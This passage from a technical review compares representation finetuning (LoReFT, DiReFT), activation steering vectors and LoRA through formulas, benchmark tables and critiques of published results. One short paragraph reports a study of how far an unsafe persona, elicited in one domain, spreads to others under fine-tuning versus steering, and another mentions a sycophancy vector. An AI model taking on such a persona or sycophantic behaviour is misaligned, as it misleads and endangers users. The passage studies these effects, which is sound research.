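Wu and colleagues define an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l\rangle$ of function, token positions and layer. A ReFT method is a set of these interventions in which no two edit the same position at the same layer.

Training uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired output $y$. The model runs with the edits in place, and the training procedure minimizes

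$$-\sum_{i} \log p_\Phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $p_\Phi$ is the edited model's probability for the next token. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss. The difference is that gradients flow back through the frozen layers and change only $R$, $W$ and $b$. Nobody has to supply contrasting examples or say which concept the edit should involve.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues edited the hidden states of only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The generated tokens are not edited directly, but the edits affect them through attention, because the model stores keys and values computed from the edited states in the KV cache and uses them at every later step. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe prompt-only steering as working mainly by changing the contents of this cache. Because only those few prompt tokens are edited, the number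 of edits doesn't grow with the length of the text.

The choice of positions matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues found that editing a single token always did worse than editing several, though editing too many could slow training down. Bao and colleagues tested placement with trained steering vectors whose task was to bring a given concept into the model's answer. Their main score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept with relevance and fluency. On Gemma 2 9B, these were the best scores in their search:

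| Tokens edited | Score |
|---|---|
| First two and last two of the prompt | 0.92 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.77 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 |
| Whole prompt and every generated token | 0.86 |

Editing the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly but spoiled the writing. This experiment covered only ten concepts per model, but editing both ends of the prompt also worked best on the two other models tested.

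### Addition and projection as special cases

A fixed steering vector is a LoReFT edit with most of its freedom removed. Set the rank to one and let $W = R$. The terms $Wh$ and $Rh$ cancel, leaving

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top b.$$

Setting $R = a^\top / \lVert a \rVert$ and $b = c\lVert a\rVert$ adds a vector $a$ at strength $c$, which is activation addition. In the original method of Turner and colleagues, the vector differs from one token to the next, so each position needs its own edit.

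Setting $W = 0$ and $b = 0$ instead gives

$$\Phi(h) = h - R^\top R h,$$

which is RepE's projection, the complete removal of one direction. With $W = (1-c)R$ and $b = 0$, LoReFT removes a fraction $c$ of it.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues write activation addition and RepE's operations as ReFT interventions, and they call the projection a special case of LoReFT. They do not equate activation addition with LoReFT at $W = R$ or list the settings of $W$ and $b$, but both follow from substituting into the formula.

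Two parts of RepE don't fit LoReFT's formula. Sign-dependent addition switches between adding and subtracting a vector when the hidden state's projection onto that vector crosses zero, and LoReFT's linear formula can't produce that jump. LoRRA doesn't fit because it trains the model's weights, as the appendix does state.

### How much the extra freedom is worth

These relations allowed a direct test, in which Wu and colleagues trained restricted versions of LoReFT on arithmetic word problems with the original LLaMA. They averaged accuracy over four test sets and three runs.

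| Edit | Accuracy in %, 7B | Accuracy in %, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a trained vector, $h + R^\top b$ | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set the coordinates to constants, $h + R^\top(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| LoReFT, $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$ | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The full edit beat the fixed vector by 11 points on the 7B model and 10 on the 13B model. On the 13B model, overwriting the coordinates with constants was enough to get most of that gain. Unlike adding a fixed vector, overwriting erases the state's previous values, so it changes each state by an amount that depends on the state, even though the target is the same. Using $W$ to compute a different target for each state added another 5.5 points on the 7B model but only 2 on the 13B model.

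The comparison probably favors LoReFT a little. The restricted versions have half as many trainable parameters, and they used settings that Wu and colleagues had tuned for the full method. Bao and colleagues later found that trained steering vectors are very sensitive to learning rates and starting values. With settings tuned for it, a steering vector might have performed somewhat closer to LoReFT.

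### The results of 2024

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues compared LoReFT with methods that train a model's weights. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on about 170,000 examples from eight multiple-choice datasets, and the model answered directly. For arithmetic, the model wrote out its working first. For instruction-following, they trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, and used GPT-4 to judge how often its answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also tested the small model RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

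| Test and model | LoReFT | LoRA | Trained numbers as % of the model's weights, LoReFT and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 0.031 and 0.826 |
| Commonsense, Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 0.026 and 0.700 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | 0.031 and 0.826 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 0.025 and 0.670 |
| Instruction-following, Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | 0.0039 and 0.1245 |
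| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 0.014 and 0.225 |

LoReFT trains far fewer parameters in every comparison, but its lead in accuracy is less consistent. On LLaMA-7B, about a third of the commonsense gap comes from one of the eight datasets, HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1% and LoRA 78.1%. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT than LoRA did, averaging 78.1% across the eight datasets on LLaMA-7B and 85.2% on Llama 3 8B.

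Wu and colleagues took many of the competing scores from earlier papers, using the DoRA paper for commonsense and two others for arithmetic and instruction-following. This saved computing time but left differences in software and training schedule uncontrolled. LoReFT had also trained for more passes over the data than LoRA. When Wu and colleagues matched the training length, LoReFT's commonsense score on LLaMA-7B fell only to 79.5%, still well ahead, but its arithmetic score fell to 39.3%, putting it further behind. They tuned their own settings on separate development data and complain that much of the literature tunes on the test sets, which would favor their competitors.

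The arithmetic deficit was largest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems, where the 7B model got 26.0% right with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tasks are harder and that the edit loses influence as the output gets longer, since it is applied only to the prompt. The instruction-following result counts against the explanation about length, because LoReFT did well there even though the answers are also long. Perhaps the edit's effect on the general style of answering lasts through a long output better than its effect on exact calculation.

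### What happened on newer models

The strongest model in these earlier results was Llama 3 8B. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested LoReFT and LoRA on the instruction-tuned version of that model and on four newer instruction-tuned models. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of math problems.

| Accuracy in % | Untuned | LoRA | LoReFT |
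|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 |

LoReFT performed worse than both LoRA and the untuned model in every case. On harder competition problems, it again did worse than LoRA on every model and beat the untuned model only once. LoRA hardly improved these models either. They could already solve most of the problems, so the test mainly measured how much each method harmed their performance.

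Liang and colleagues looked for the cause in a related method that multiplies each coordinate by a trained number and adds a trained vector. The multipliers changed little in training, so the method worked much like adding a fixed vector. When the untuned model was given the opening words of the edited model's solutions to 100 problems, it did worse than when it started from scratch, and longer openings hurt more. They also found a direction along which the model encodes the size of numbers, and showed that pushing along it produces wrong sums. More than 1,000 of the edits they measured pushed hard enough along this direction to matter. But number-related mistakes made up only 18.4% of all errors, and they did not examine LoReFT itself in this analysis.

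Their remedy trains on the opening of each solution, edits only the first tokens of the answer and limits the length of the vector. On the three problem sets, it beat LoRA by 0.2 to 2 points with all five models. Editing hidden states therefore does not necessarily cause the deficit in arithmetic reported in 2024.

A flaw in the original code may have contributed to LoReFT's trouble. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), who include several of ReFT's inventors, point out in *PreFT* that the 2024 code gave $W$ random starting values. The untrained edit therefore disrupted the model's normal behavior, and early training went into undoing the harm. Starting from $W = R$ and $b = 0$ makes the edit do nothing at first. With this change and a rescaling, increasing the rank reliably improved LoReFT, which it had not done before. Liang and colleagues published half a year before the correction,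 so their numbers may understate what LoReFT can do.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues then compared LoRA with DiReFT, which they had found to be the more effective version of ReFT. They trained the base Llama 3.1 8B model on general instructions and scored it on a combined measure of instruction-following, knowledge and arithmetic. When both methods were applied at every token with roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters, DiReFT scored 52.7 and LoRA 49.6. Rank-4 DiReFT also beat rank-4 LoRA, 50.6 to 48.9, with about a tenth as many trainable parameters. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, however, rank-4 LoRA scored higher, 19.0 to 16.5.

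A further experiment used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to GSM8K problems. At similar parameter counts, DiReFT scored 66.9% on the 8B model and LoRA scored 67.0%. The arithmetic deficit disappeared, at least when DiReFT could edit every token. Restricting DiReFT to the prompt lowered its score by nearly 7 points, and the same restriction lowered LoRA's by about 8. But these runs are noisy. LoRA's score fell from 67.0% to 53.5% when its rank rose from 1 to 8, which is hard to explain except by unstable training.

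The group also tested whether a prompt-only edit fades as the output grows. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write texts of a requested length, up to tens of thousands of tokens. Prompt-only LoRA followed the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA at every range, so distance alone did not weaken it. Prompt-only DiReFT did not follow the requested length and produced far too much text, often until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. DiReFT applied at every token did not have this problem. The prompt-only DiReFT edit still had a strong effect late in the text but no longer tracked what the user had asked for, so the old explanation that a longer output dilutes the edit needs revising.

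A smaller comparison also favors LoRA. In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage and got 85.05% accuracy with LoRA and 83.36% with a LoReFT edit at a single layer. Hill mainly claims that the two work better in sequence, because three rounds of LoRA followed by three of LoReFT reached 85.17%, or four more correct answers out of 3,270 than twenty rounds of LoRA alone. Hill did not test three rounds of LoRA alone, so the LoReFT stage may have contributed nothing.

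It isn't clear that LoReFT beats a fixed vector at inserting a concept into a reply. Bao and colleagues trained a steering vector's strength together with its direction and added the vector to only four prompt tokens. It scored 0.758 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.859 on Gemma 2 9B, on the same 0-to-2 scale. Rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.777, though Bao and colleagues took those figures from an earlier study. An instruction like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" requires roughly the same change to the hidden states whatever the prompt, so being able to adapt that change may help little.

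Reviews of the field are more favorable, partly because they rely on older evidence. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates ReFT highly for reliability and generalization, based on the 2024 paper. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* covers 25 papers that compare fine-tuning with methods that edit hidden states, including ReFT. It finds the hidden-state methods more effective in 72% of comparisons and fine-tuning more effective in 20%. These figures combine many methods and tasks, so they don't show how LoReFT in particular compares with fine-tuning.

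On the evidence so far, LoReFT's accuracy advantage did not carry over to math on newer models, though DiReFT partly kept the advantage of training few parameters. None of these later studies repeated the full commonsense test, where LoReFT's lead was clearest.

### Does the trained subspace have a meaning?

Wu and colleagues call ReFT more interpretable than any existing method of efficient fine-tuning. The claim has some merit. LoRA changes matrices throughout the network, while a LoReFT edit changes hidden states along only a few directions, at known layers and tokens, so a researcher can record exactly how it changed each state.

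But knowing where an edit acts doesn't tell us what it represents. Distributed alignment search trains $R$ to confirm a hypothesis the researcher stated in advance, for instance that the subspace holds the country. LoReFT trains $R$ only to make the desired outputs more likely, so the directions it learns might correspond to a concept, a mixture of several, or nothing a person would recognize.

The individual rows of $R$ are arbitrary in any case. Multiply $R$, $W$ and $b$ by the same $r \times r$ rotation matrix $Q$, and the edit becomes

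$$h + R^\top Q^\top (QWh + Qb - QRh) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The rows have changed and the edit hasn't. Only the subspace as a whole could have a meaning.

An experiment in the 2024 paper shows that a trained direction need not represent a recognizable concept. Wu and colleagues applied a rank-one edit with a constant target, which has 4,097 trainable numbers, to the last token of a short, meaningless prompt. They trained it to make LLaMA-7B recite the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and it recovered 2,048 tokens without a mistake. With random tokens, the models recovered no more than 128. LLaMA-7B had presumably memorized most of the book already, and the edit triggered its recall. Someone who found this direction without knowing how it was trained would have little reason to associate it with Alice.

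Wu and colleagues argue that their results seriously challenge efforts to understand single neurons, since a subspace spread over many neurons can control so many tasks. The Alice experiment is a reason for caution, because it shows that a direction can control the output but doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

Developers can partly control what each part of a ReFT edit does through the training data. Wu and colleagues split a rank-8 edit into two halves, training one to continue English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both halves switched on, the model answered questions in German, a combination it had not been trained on. They printed two examples and gave no success rate. A later rank-one variant, ReFT-r1, trains its single direction on examples of one named concept. The concept's name describes the training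 data, so developers need separate tests to find out what else the direction affects.

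## How does editing hidden states differ from fine-tuning the weights?

A developer can merge a LoRA update into the model's weights after training, but a ReFT edit acts on the residual stream, which has no weights to merge it into. In the simplest case, a fixed steering vector, editing the hidden states can be exactly equivalent to changing the weights.

### A fixed vector is a bias

Many layers multiply their input by a matrix and then add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias. If $m$ stands for the activity inside an MLP and $W_d$ for its last matrix, the output is $W_d m + b$. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ gives

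$$(W_d m + b) + \alpha v = W_d m + (b + \alpha v).$$

A developer who wants the vector at every token can therefore add it to the MLP's output bias once and run the model with ordinary software. This also works for a vector added after the whole layer, because the layer's output is $h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$, and adding $v$ to the MLP's output changes that sum by $v$. The MLPs in Llama models have no bias, so the developer has to create one.

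Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this equivalence to write steering and fine-tuning as one formula. A layer with matrix $W$ and bias $b$ becomes

$$(W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + \alpha\,\Delta b).$$

The table applies it to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Method | Added to the layer's output | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | $\alpha(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |
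| LoRA, rank 8 | $\alpha BA h$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $\alpha \Delta b$ | 4,096 |

Only the steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input $h$.

The equivalence fails when the edit applies to only some tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the user's prompt, and Turner and colleagues add theirs only at the first few positions. An MLP applies the same weights to each token's state and receives no other input. If the state $(2,4)$ occurs once in the prompt and once in the answer, the MLP returns the same output both times, so no bias can change the output in the answer without also changing it in the prompt.

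### Why most other edits don't merge

Now take an edit that depends on the state, $h \to h + Mh$, where $M$ is a trained matrix. LoReFT has this form, plus a constant. Applied after the whole layer, it multiplies both parts of the sum:

$$(I + M)(h' + W_d m) = h' + (I + M)W_d m + M h'.$$

A developer can produce the middle term by replacing $W_d$ with $(I+M)W_d$. The last term requires a matrix that multiplies $h'$ directly and adds the result to the stream, and the layer doesn't contain one. The skip connection copies $h'$ unchanged, and the MLP processes $h'$ only through a non-linear function. A developer could add the matrix to the model, but it would be a new component that takes extra compute to run.

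Projection can be an exception, because it can sometimes be built into the weights. To remove a unit vector $v$ at every token and after every component, one can multiply each matrix that writes to the residual stream by $I - vv^\top$ and apply the same projection to the tokens' starting vectors and any biases. The model then can't write anything along $v$. This edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. A projection at only one layer generally has no equivalent weight edit, because earlier layers must still be able to use $v$.

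### A first-order comparison

An edit that can't be merged may still imitate fine-tuning closely. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when it should. They use "steering" for a trained edit that depends on the hidden state,

$$h \to h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h),$$

where $W_1$ reduces the state to $r$ numbers, $W_2$ turns them back into a full vector, and $\sigma$ is either a non-linear function or nothing at all. This is close to DiReFT. It is a long way from subtracting "Hate" from "Love", so their results are not evidence about activation addition.

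Their analysis concerns the gated MLP that most current models use. It has two branches, $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$, which it combines as

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d m, \qquad m = \sigma(a_g) \odot a_u,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A small edit $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input changes the output by approximately

$$W_d\big[\,\sigma'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \sigma(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\,\big].$$

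Small changes to the three weight matrices change it by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\,\sigma'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \sigma(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\,\big].$$

The bracketed terms have the same form. Fine-tuning also has the term $(\Delta W_d)m$, which changes how the MLP's hidden activations are combined into its output. An edit before the MLP has no matching term, but an edit after the MLP can supply it because it adds directly to the output.

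Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit after the MLP can account for updates that an edit before it can't. The formulas support this less firmly than the wording suggests. Even the brackets agree only if a single $\Delta h$ satisfies both $W_g \Delta h = \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u \Delta h = \Delta W_u h$, which usually isn't possible. But the MLP's output has no more dimensions than its input, so for any one state there may well be a $\Delta h$ that produces the right output, including the missing term. The analysis is best taken as a guide to where a simple edit that has to work for all states at once is likely to do well.

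Both formulas also hold only for small changes. For example, if the state is a single number, $h = 2$, all the weights are 1, and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the MLP returns $2 \times 2 = 4$. Raising $h$ by 0.1 gives 4.41, and the formula predicts 4.40. Raising it by 2 gives 16, but the formula predicts 12.

### Editing after the whole layer

Fine-tuning changes attention as well as the MLP, so Adila and colleagues define an ideal edit as the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the original model's, and ask where a simple edit could best approximate it. They favor the point after the skip connection, where the residual stream contains the contributions of attention, the MLP and all earlier layers. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's full output. This is only rough support for their choice, because the ratio measures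 the states rather than the change fine-tuning makes to them.

Their appendix has a clearer argument. If an MLP outputs zero for every input, an edit computed from that output must add the same vector for every input, while an edit computed from the full hidden state can still vary with the input. The advantage comes from what the edit takes as input. A fixed vector takes no input, so adding it to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the full state.

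A disadvantage of editing after the layer is that the MLP's output is already mixed with everything else in the residual stream, and the edit may not be able to separate them. Adila and colleagues prove that the resulting error stays small as long as the MLP roughly preserves which inputs lie close together.

### Functions that one method can reach and the other can't

A second argument from the same paper doesn't depend on the changes being small. For example, a layer might take a number $x$ and return $x + F(x)$, where $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $x$ for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The skip connection carries $x$, and the MLP computes $F(x)$.

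Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight can scale $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged, so it gives $x + aF(x)$ for any $a$. A linear edit after the layer has to scale both terms by the same factor, which gives $c\,(x + F(x))$ for any $c$.

| Target | Value at $x=-1$ | Value at $x=1$ | Weight change alone | Edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $-1$ | $1$ | Yes, $a=0$ | No |
| $2x + 2F(x)$ | $-2$ | $4$ | No | Yes, $c=2$ |
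| $\lvert x\rvert$ | $1$ | $1$ | No | No |

At $x=-1$ the MLP adds nothing, so fine-tuning alone always leaves the output at $-1$. The edit alone always makes the output at $x=1$ equal to $-2$ times the output at $x=-1$. Using both, with $a=-2$ and $c=-1$, gives $-x + 2F(x)$, which is $\lvert x\rvert$.

The example holds $F$ fixed and considers one layer. A real MLP has thousands of inner units, and two of them are enough to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so fine-tuning could change the coefficient of $x$. Adila and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $F$ can't reproduce its own input. They also concede that in a real model, $x$ and $F(x)$ may lie along different directions, in which case an edit could separate them, though perhaps only with very large weights. The example therefore gives a reason to expect that the methods complement each other, but experiments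 are needed to show how much that matters.

### How close trained edits come to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained their edit at every layer and compared it with full fine-tuning on six tests covering commonsense questions, reading, math and the evaluation of nested lists. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning. LoRA trained about 0.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, ReFT and the rank-8 edit 0.04%, and the fixed vectors 0.003%.

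| Points above or below full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT | Rank-8 edit | One fixed vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that its method comes within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. They don't support its claim to beat LoRA consistently, since LoRA did better on Qwen 3 4B. The fixed vectors in the last column, which a developer could store as biases if they apply at every token, got within 5 points of full fine-tuning on average. Making the edit depend on the state closed most of the remaining gap.

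The averages are less precise than they look. Full fine-tuning had only one run per setting, while the other methods had five. Full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B scored 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing would score about 50%, so differences on that test mostly reflect guessing. ReFT edited only selected positions in the prompt, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues have since found that this restriction can lower scores by several points.

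Results on open-ended answers are too close to rank the methods. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and had its answers judged against GPT-4 Turbo's. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of the time, their edit 11.0 to 11.3%, ReFT at all layers 11.0% and the better LoRA setting 10.5%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. The difference was clearer after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 84.3 to 84.7% with their edit and 81.5% with LoRA. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found no difference between DiReFT and LoRA in a similar experiment on a larger model, so the advantage of editing hidden states may depend on the model or the setup.

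Adila and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. Their theory is local, so it may fail for large changes. They edited hidden states after the whole layer and at every layer at once, so the experiments don't fully show which of these choices helped. They mostly measured accuracy and parameter counts, and did not study in depth speed, memory use or behavior on unfamiliar kinds of input.

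### Training weights and edits together

If weight changes and edits complement each other, training both should beat training either. Adila and colleagues found that simply combining them brought little. Early in training, both sets of matrices respond to the same errors and tend to learn the same directions. Their remedy is to remove from the edit's output matrix $W_2$ everything that lies in the space that LoRA's matrix $B$ can already reach:

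$$W_2 \to (I - VV^\top)\,W_2,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the output space of $B$. This did better than unconstrained joint training in seven of nine comparisons and worse in one.

The paper reports gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. The figure appears to come from Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA, which has about as many trainable parameters as joint training, scored 88.4% without editing hidden states. Across nine comparisons with the best single method, joint training scored higher in four, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied in one and scored lower in four, once by 5 points. The constraint seems useful, but the evidence for joint training is weak so far.

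Hill's HEFT fine-tunes the weights first, then trains an edit to the hidden states. Hill trained LoRA on Llama 2 7B, merged it into the weights and froze the result, then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit at layer 15, applied to the last token of the prompt. The accuracy gain over LoRA alone was negligible, so the remaining claimed advantage is speed. Hill reports 1 hour 23 minutes for three rounds of each stage, against 6 hours 52 minutes for twenty rounds of LoRA.

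The two times are consistent with about 21 minutes per round of LoRA and 7 per round of LoReFT, so the saving comes from training for fewer rounds. Fewer rounds might have been enough for LoRA alone, too. The difference in time per round is also hard to interpret, because Hill's published code pads every LoRA example to 2,048 tokens and processes them one at a time, but processes LoReFT examples in batches of eight. Extending training to twenty rounds of each stage raised accuracy to 85.47% and took over nine hours. Hill tested only BoolQ, did not try the reverse order, and did not tune the settings extensively.

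### Turning a LoRA update into a steering vector

RepE's LoRRA trains weights to reproduce an edit to the hidden states. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go in the other direction. They start from several LoRA updates, one per behavior, and give each a strength $s_k$. For a small strength, the change in a hidden state is approximately $s_k$ times the derivative

$$\frac{\partial h_\ell(x, s)}{\partial s_k}\bigg|_{s=0}.$$

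This derivative is a direction in the hidden states, but it varies with the prompt $x$. Averaging it over a set of prompts gives one fixed steering vector. If the derivative were $(2,1)$ on half the prompts and $(2,-1)$ on the other half, the steering vector would be $(2,0)$, which keeps the effect the update has on every prompt but loses the effect that varies with the prompt.

Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on the errors from the first-order approximation and from averaging. The first bound grows with the square of the strengths, so doubling them can quadruple it. The averaging error depends on how much the derivative changes from prompt to prompt. They report that their vectors control single and combined behaviors more accurately than existing steering methods, but a fixed vector can replace a LoRA update only to the extent that the update has roughly the same effect across inputs.

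Some fine-tuning apparently has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, which adds a constant bias to the hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares hidden states before and after training on a narrow subject and finds a persistent bias that points to the subject. The bias was still detectable when the fine-tuned model was compared with the raw base model, although that difference also includes the effects of chat training. This may explain why a vector can imitate narrow training, but there is less reason to expect a vector to imitate training in a skill such as arithmetic, which requires different changes for different inputs.

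### Generalization, data and forgetting

Fine-tuning and steering may generalize differently even though their formulas are similar. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied how far an unsafe persona, elicited in one domain, carries over to others. When only one group of layers was fine-tuned at a time, the persona carried over less the deeper those layers were. Steering at single layers showed no such trend and produced the most unsafe behavior at a middle layer. The steering measurements were noisy at layers where steering had little effect. Still, a developer can't assume that the best layer for a steering vector is also the layer where training would generalize most.

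Data needs are hard to compare because difference-in-means learns from contrasting examples, while ReFT and LoRA learn from desired outputs. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained LoReFT on 1,000 instruction examples and got a win rate of 81.9%, slightly above the 81.5% for LoRA trained on 64 times as many. So 1,000 examples can be enough for LoReFT. But they didn't train LoRA on the small set, and it might have done equally well, so the result doesn't show that LoReFT needs less data.

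Both steering and fine-tuning can cause forgetting, the loss of abilities they were not meant to affect. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tested steered models on unrelated MMLU questions and found negligible losses for most tasks at moderate strength. It also found some large drops, which the researchers traced to high strengths, up to 32 for the sycophancy vector. They recommend a strength of 1. Hill cites work by Shuttleworth and colleagues which found that LoRA fine-tuning introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices and linked them to forgetting.

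A fair comparison needs to hold the intended effect constant, since a weak edit may cause no forgetting but also fail to produce that effect. Xu and colleagues came closer by varying the strength of vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight changes on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, they used two matching answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They measured *preference*, the log-odds of one answer against the other, and *utility*, the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else.

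For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give a preference of $\log 2 = 0.69$ and a utility of $\log(0.03/0.97) = -3.5$. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.004 and 0.0005, preference rises to 2.1 but utility falls to $-5.4$. With all three methods, preference first rose roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on either side.

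This suggests the trade-off between control and coherence isn't unique to steering. The measure of utility is narrow, though, because a model that writes a good third answer loses points. The ordinary weight changes were also limited to one MLP matrix, so the result may not extend to full fine-tuning.

### Memory and compute

Advocates of steering often say it takes few computing resources. Zhengxuan Wu, one of ReFT's inventors, gave figures for this in Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) and argued that a prompt takes only slightly more. The argument is reasonable, but many of the figures are wrong.

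A model's KV cache stores keys and values for every token at every layer. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the cache holds $2 \times 4096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ numbers per token, or about 1.07 billion for a text of 4,096 tokens. A steering vector has 4,096 numbers, which is 0.0004% of the cache's total. The post gives 0.02% because it counts keys and values as only 64 numbers wide each, which is roughly the width of one attention head. A rank-8 LoRA or ReFT edit at one layer is 0.006% of the cache's size, compared with 0.39% in the post. Many newer models share keys and values between heads, which makes the cache smaller and these percentages a few times larger.

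A 100-token instruction takes up 2.4% of the same cache, regardless of the cache's width. It needs about 52 megabytes, 6,400 times as much memory as the vector's 8 kilobytes. A 400-token instruction takes up 9.8% of the cache, or 2.4% if the text is 16,384 tokens long. Stanford NLP puts the overhead of such a prompt below 0.06% for texts of more than 4,000 tokens, which can't be right for memory.

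The figures for compute disagree with one another. These are the shares that an instruction adds to the cost of generating one token in a text of 16,384 tokens:

| Source of the figure | 50-token instruction | 400-token instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The post's text | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| The post's table | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| The post's formula with its own numbers | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| The same formula at full width | 0.23% | 1.8% |

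The formula also leaves out the MLPs. Including them lowers the figures in the last row by about a third for a model with the proportions of Llama 2 7B. The corrected overhead is still modest, so Wu is still right that efficiency alone is a poor reason to replace a short instruction with an edit. The same conclusion doesn't apply to a long instruction in a service with many simultaneous users.

A merged LoRA update or a vector stored as a bias adds practically no computation when the model runs. ReFT's prompt-only edits add a small, fixed amount. Editing every layer at every token, as Adila and colleagues do, adds about 2 million multiplications per token to a model that already needs about 7 billion. That is an increase of about 0.03%, although many small operations can slow a graphics processor by more than that.

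The methods differ more in the preparation they require. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimizer keeps a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which can take several times as much memory as the model itself. LoRA and ReFT keep these only for the few numbers they train, but they still send gradients back through frozen layers. Averaging hidden states requires no gradients. For one method of this kind, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation and no more graphics memory than running the model takes. Training can also be quick. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

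### Undoing, adjusting and sharing a change

The table compares the methods for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 bits per number. LoRA and the edit have rank 8.

| | Fixed vector, one layer | State-dependent edit, all layers | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 8 kilobytes | 4 megabytes | About 40 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Merges into the model | Yes, if it applies at every token | Generally not | Yes | Already in the weights |
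| How to undo it | Stop adding it | Switch it off | Switch it off, or subtract it after merging | Reload the original weights |

Like steering, LoRA is reversible as long as the developer doesn't merge the update into the weights. Its strength can also be adjusted while the model runs, because the multiplier $\alpha$ in the formula of Xu and colleagues scales $BA$ just as it scales a vector. Merging the update, or storing a vector as a bias, gives up this flexibility. A developer who wants a different strength for each user has to keep the change separate and accept a small amount of extra computation.

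Later training can also alter a change stored in the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers embedded a steering edit in the weights of several models, which cut their average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, the edited models still averaged 59.4 tokens, while models given the same training without the edit averaged 95.9. However, the researchers found that embedded steering weakens more when the new training data works against it, and that the outcome depends on the model.

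A company can offer fine-tuning more easily than steering to customers who lack access to a model's internals. It can train a hosted model on a customer's examples and return only the model's answers. To offer steering, the company must either expose the hidden states or build an interface for submitting vectors, and a customer who wants to compute a vector must first be able to read the hidden states.

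## What does steering with sparse autoencoder features add?

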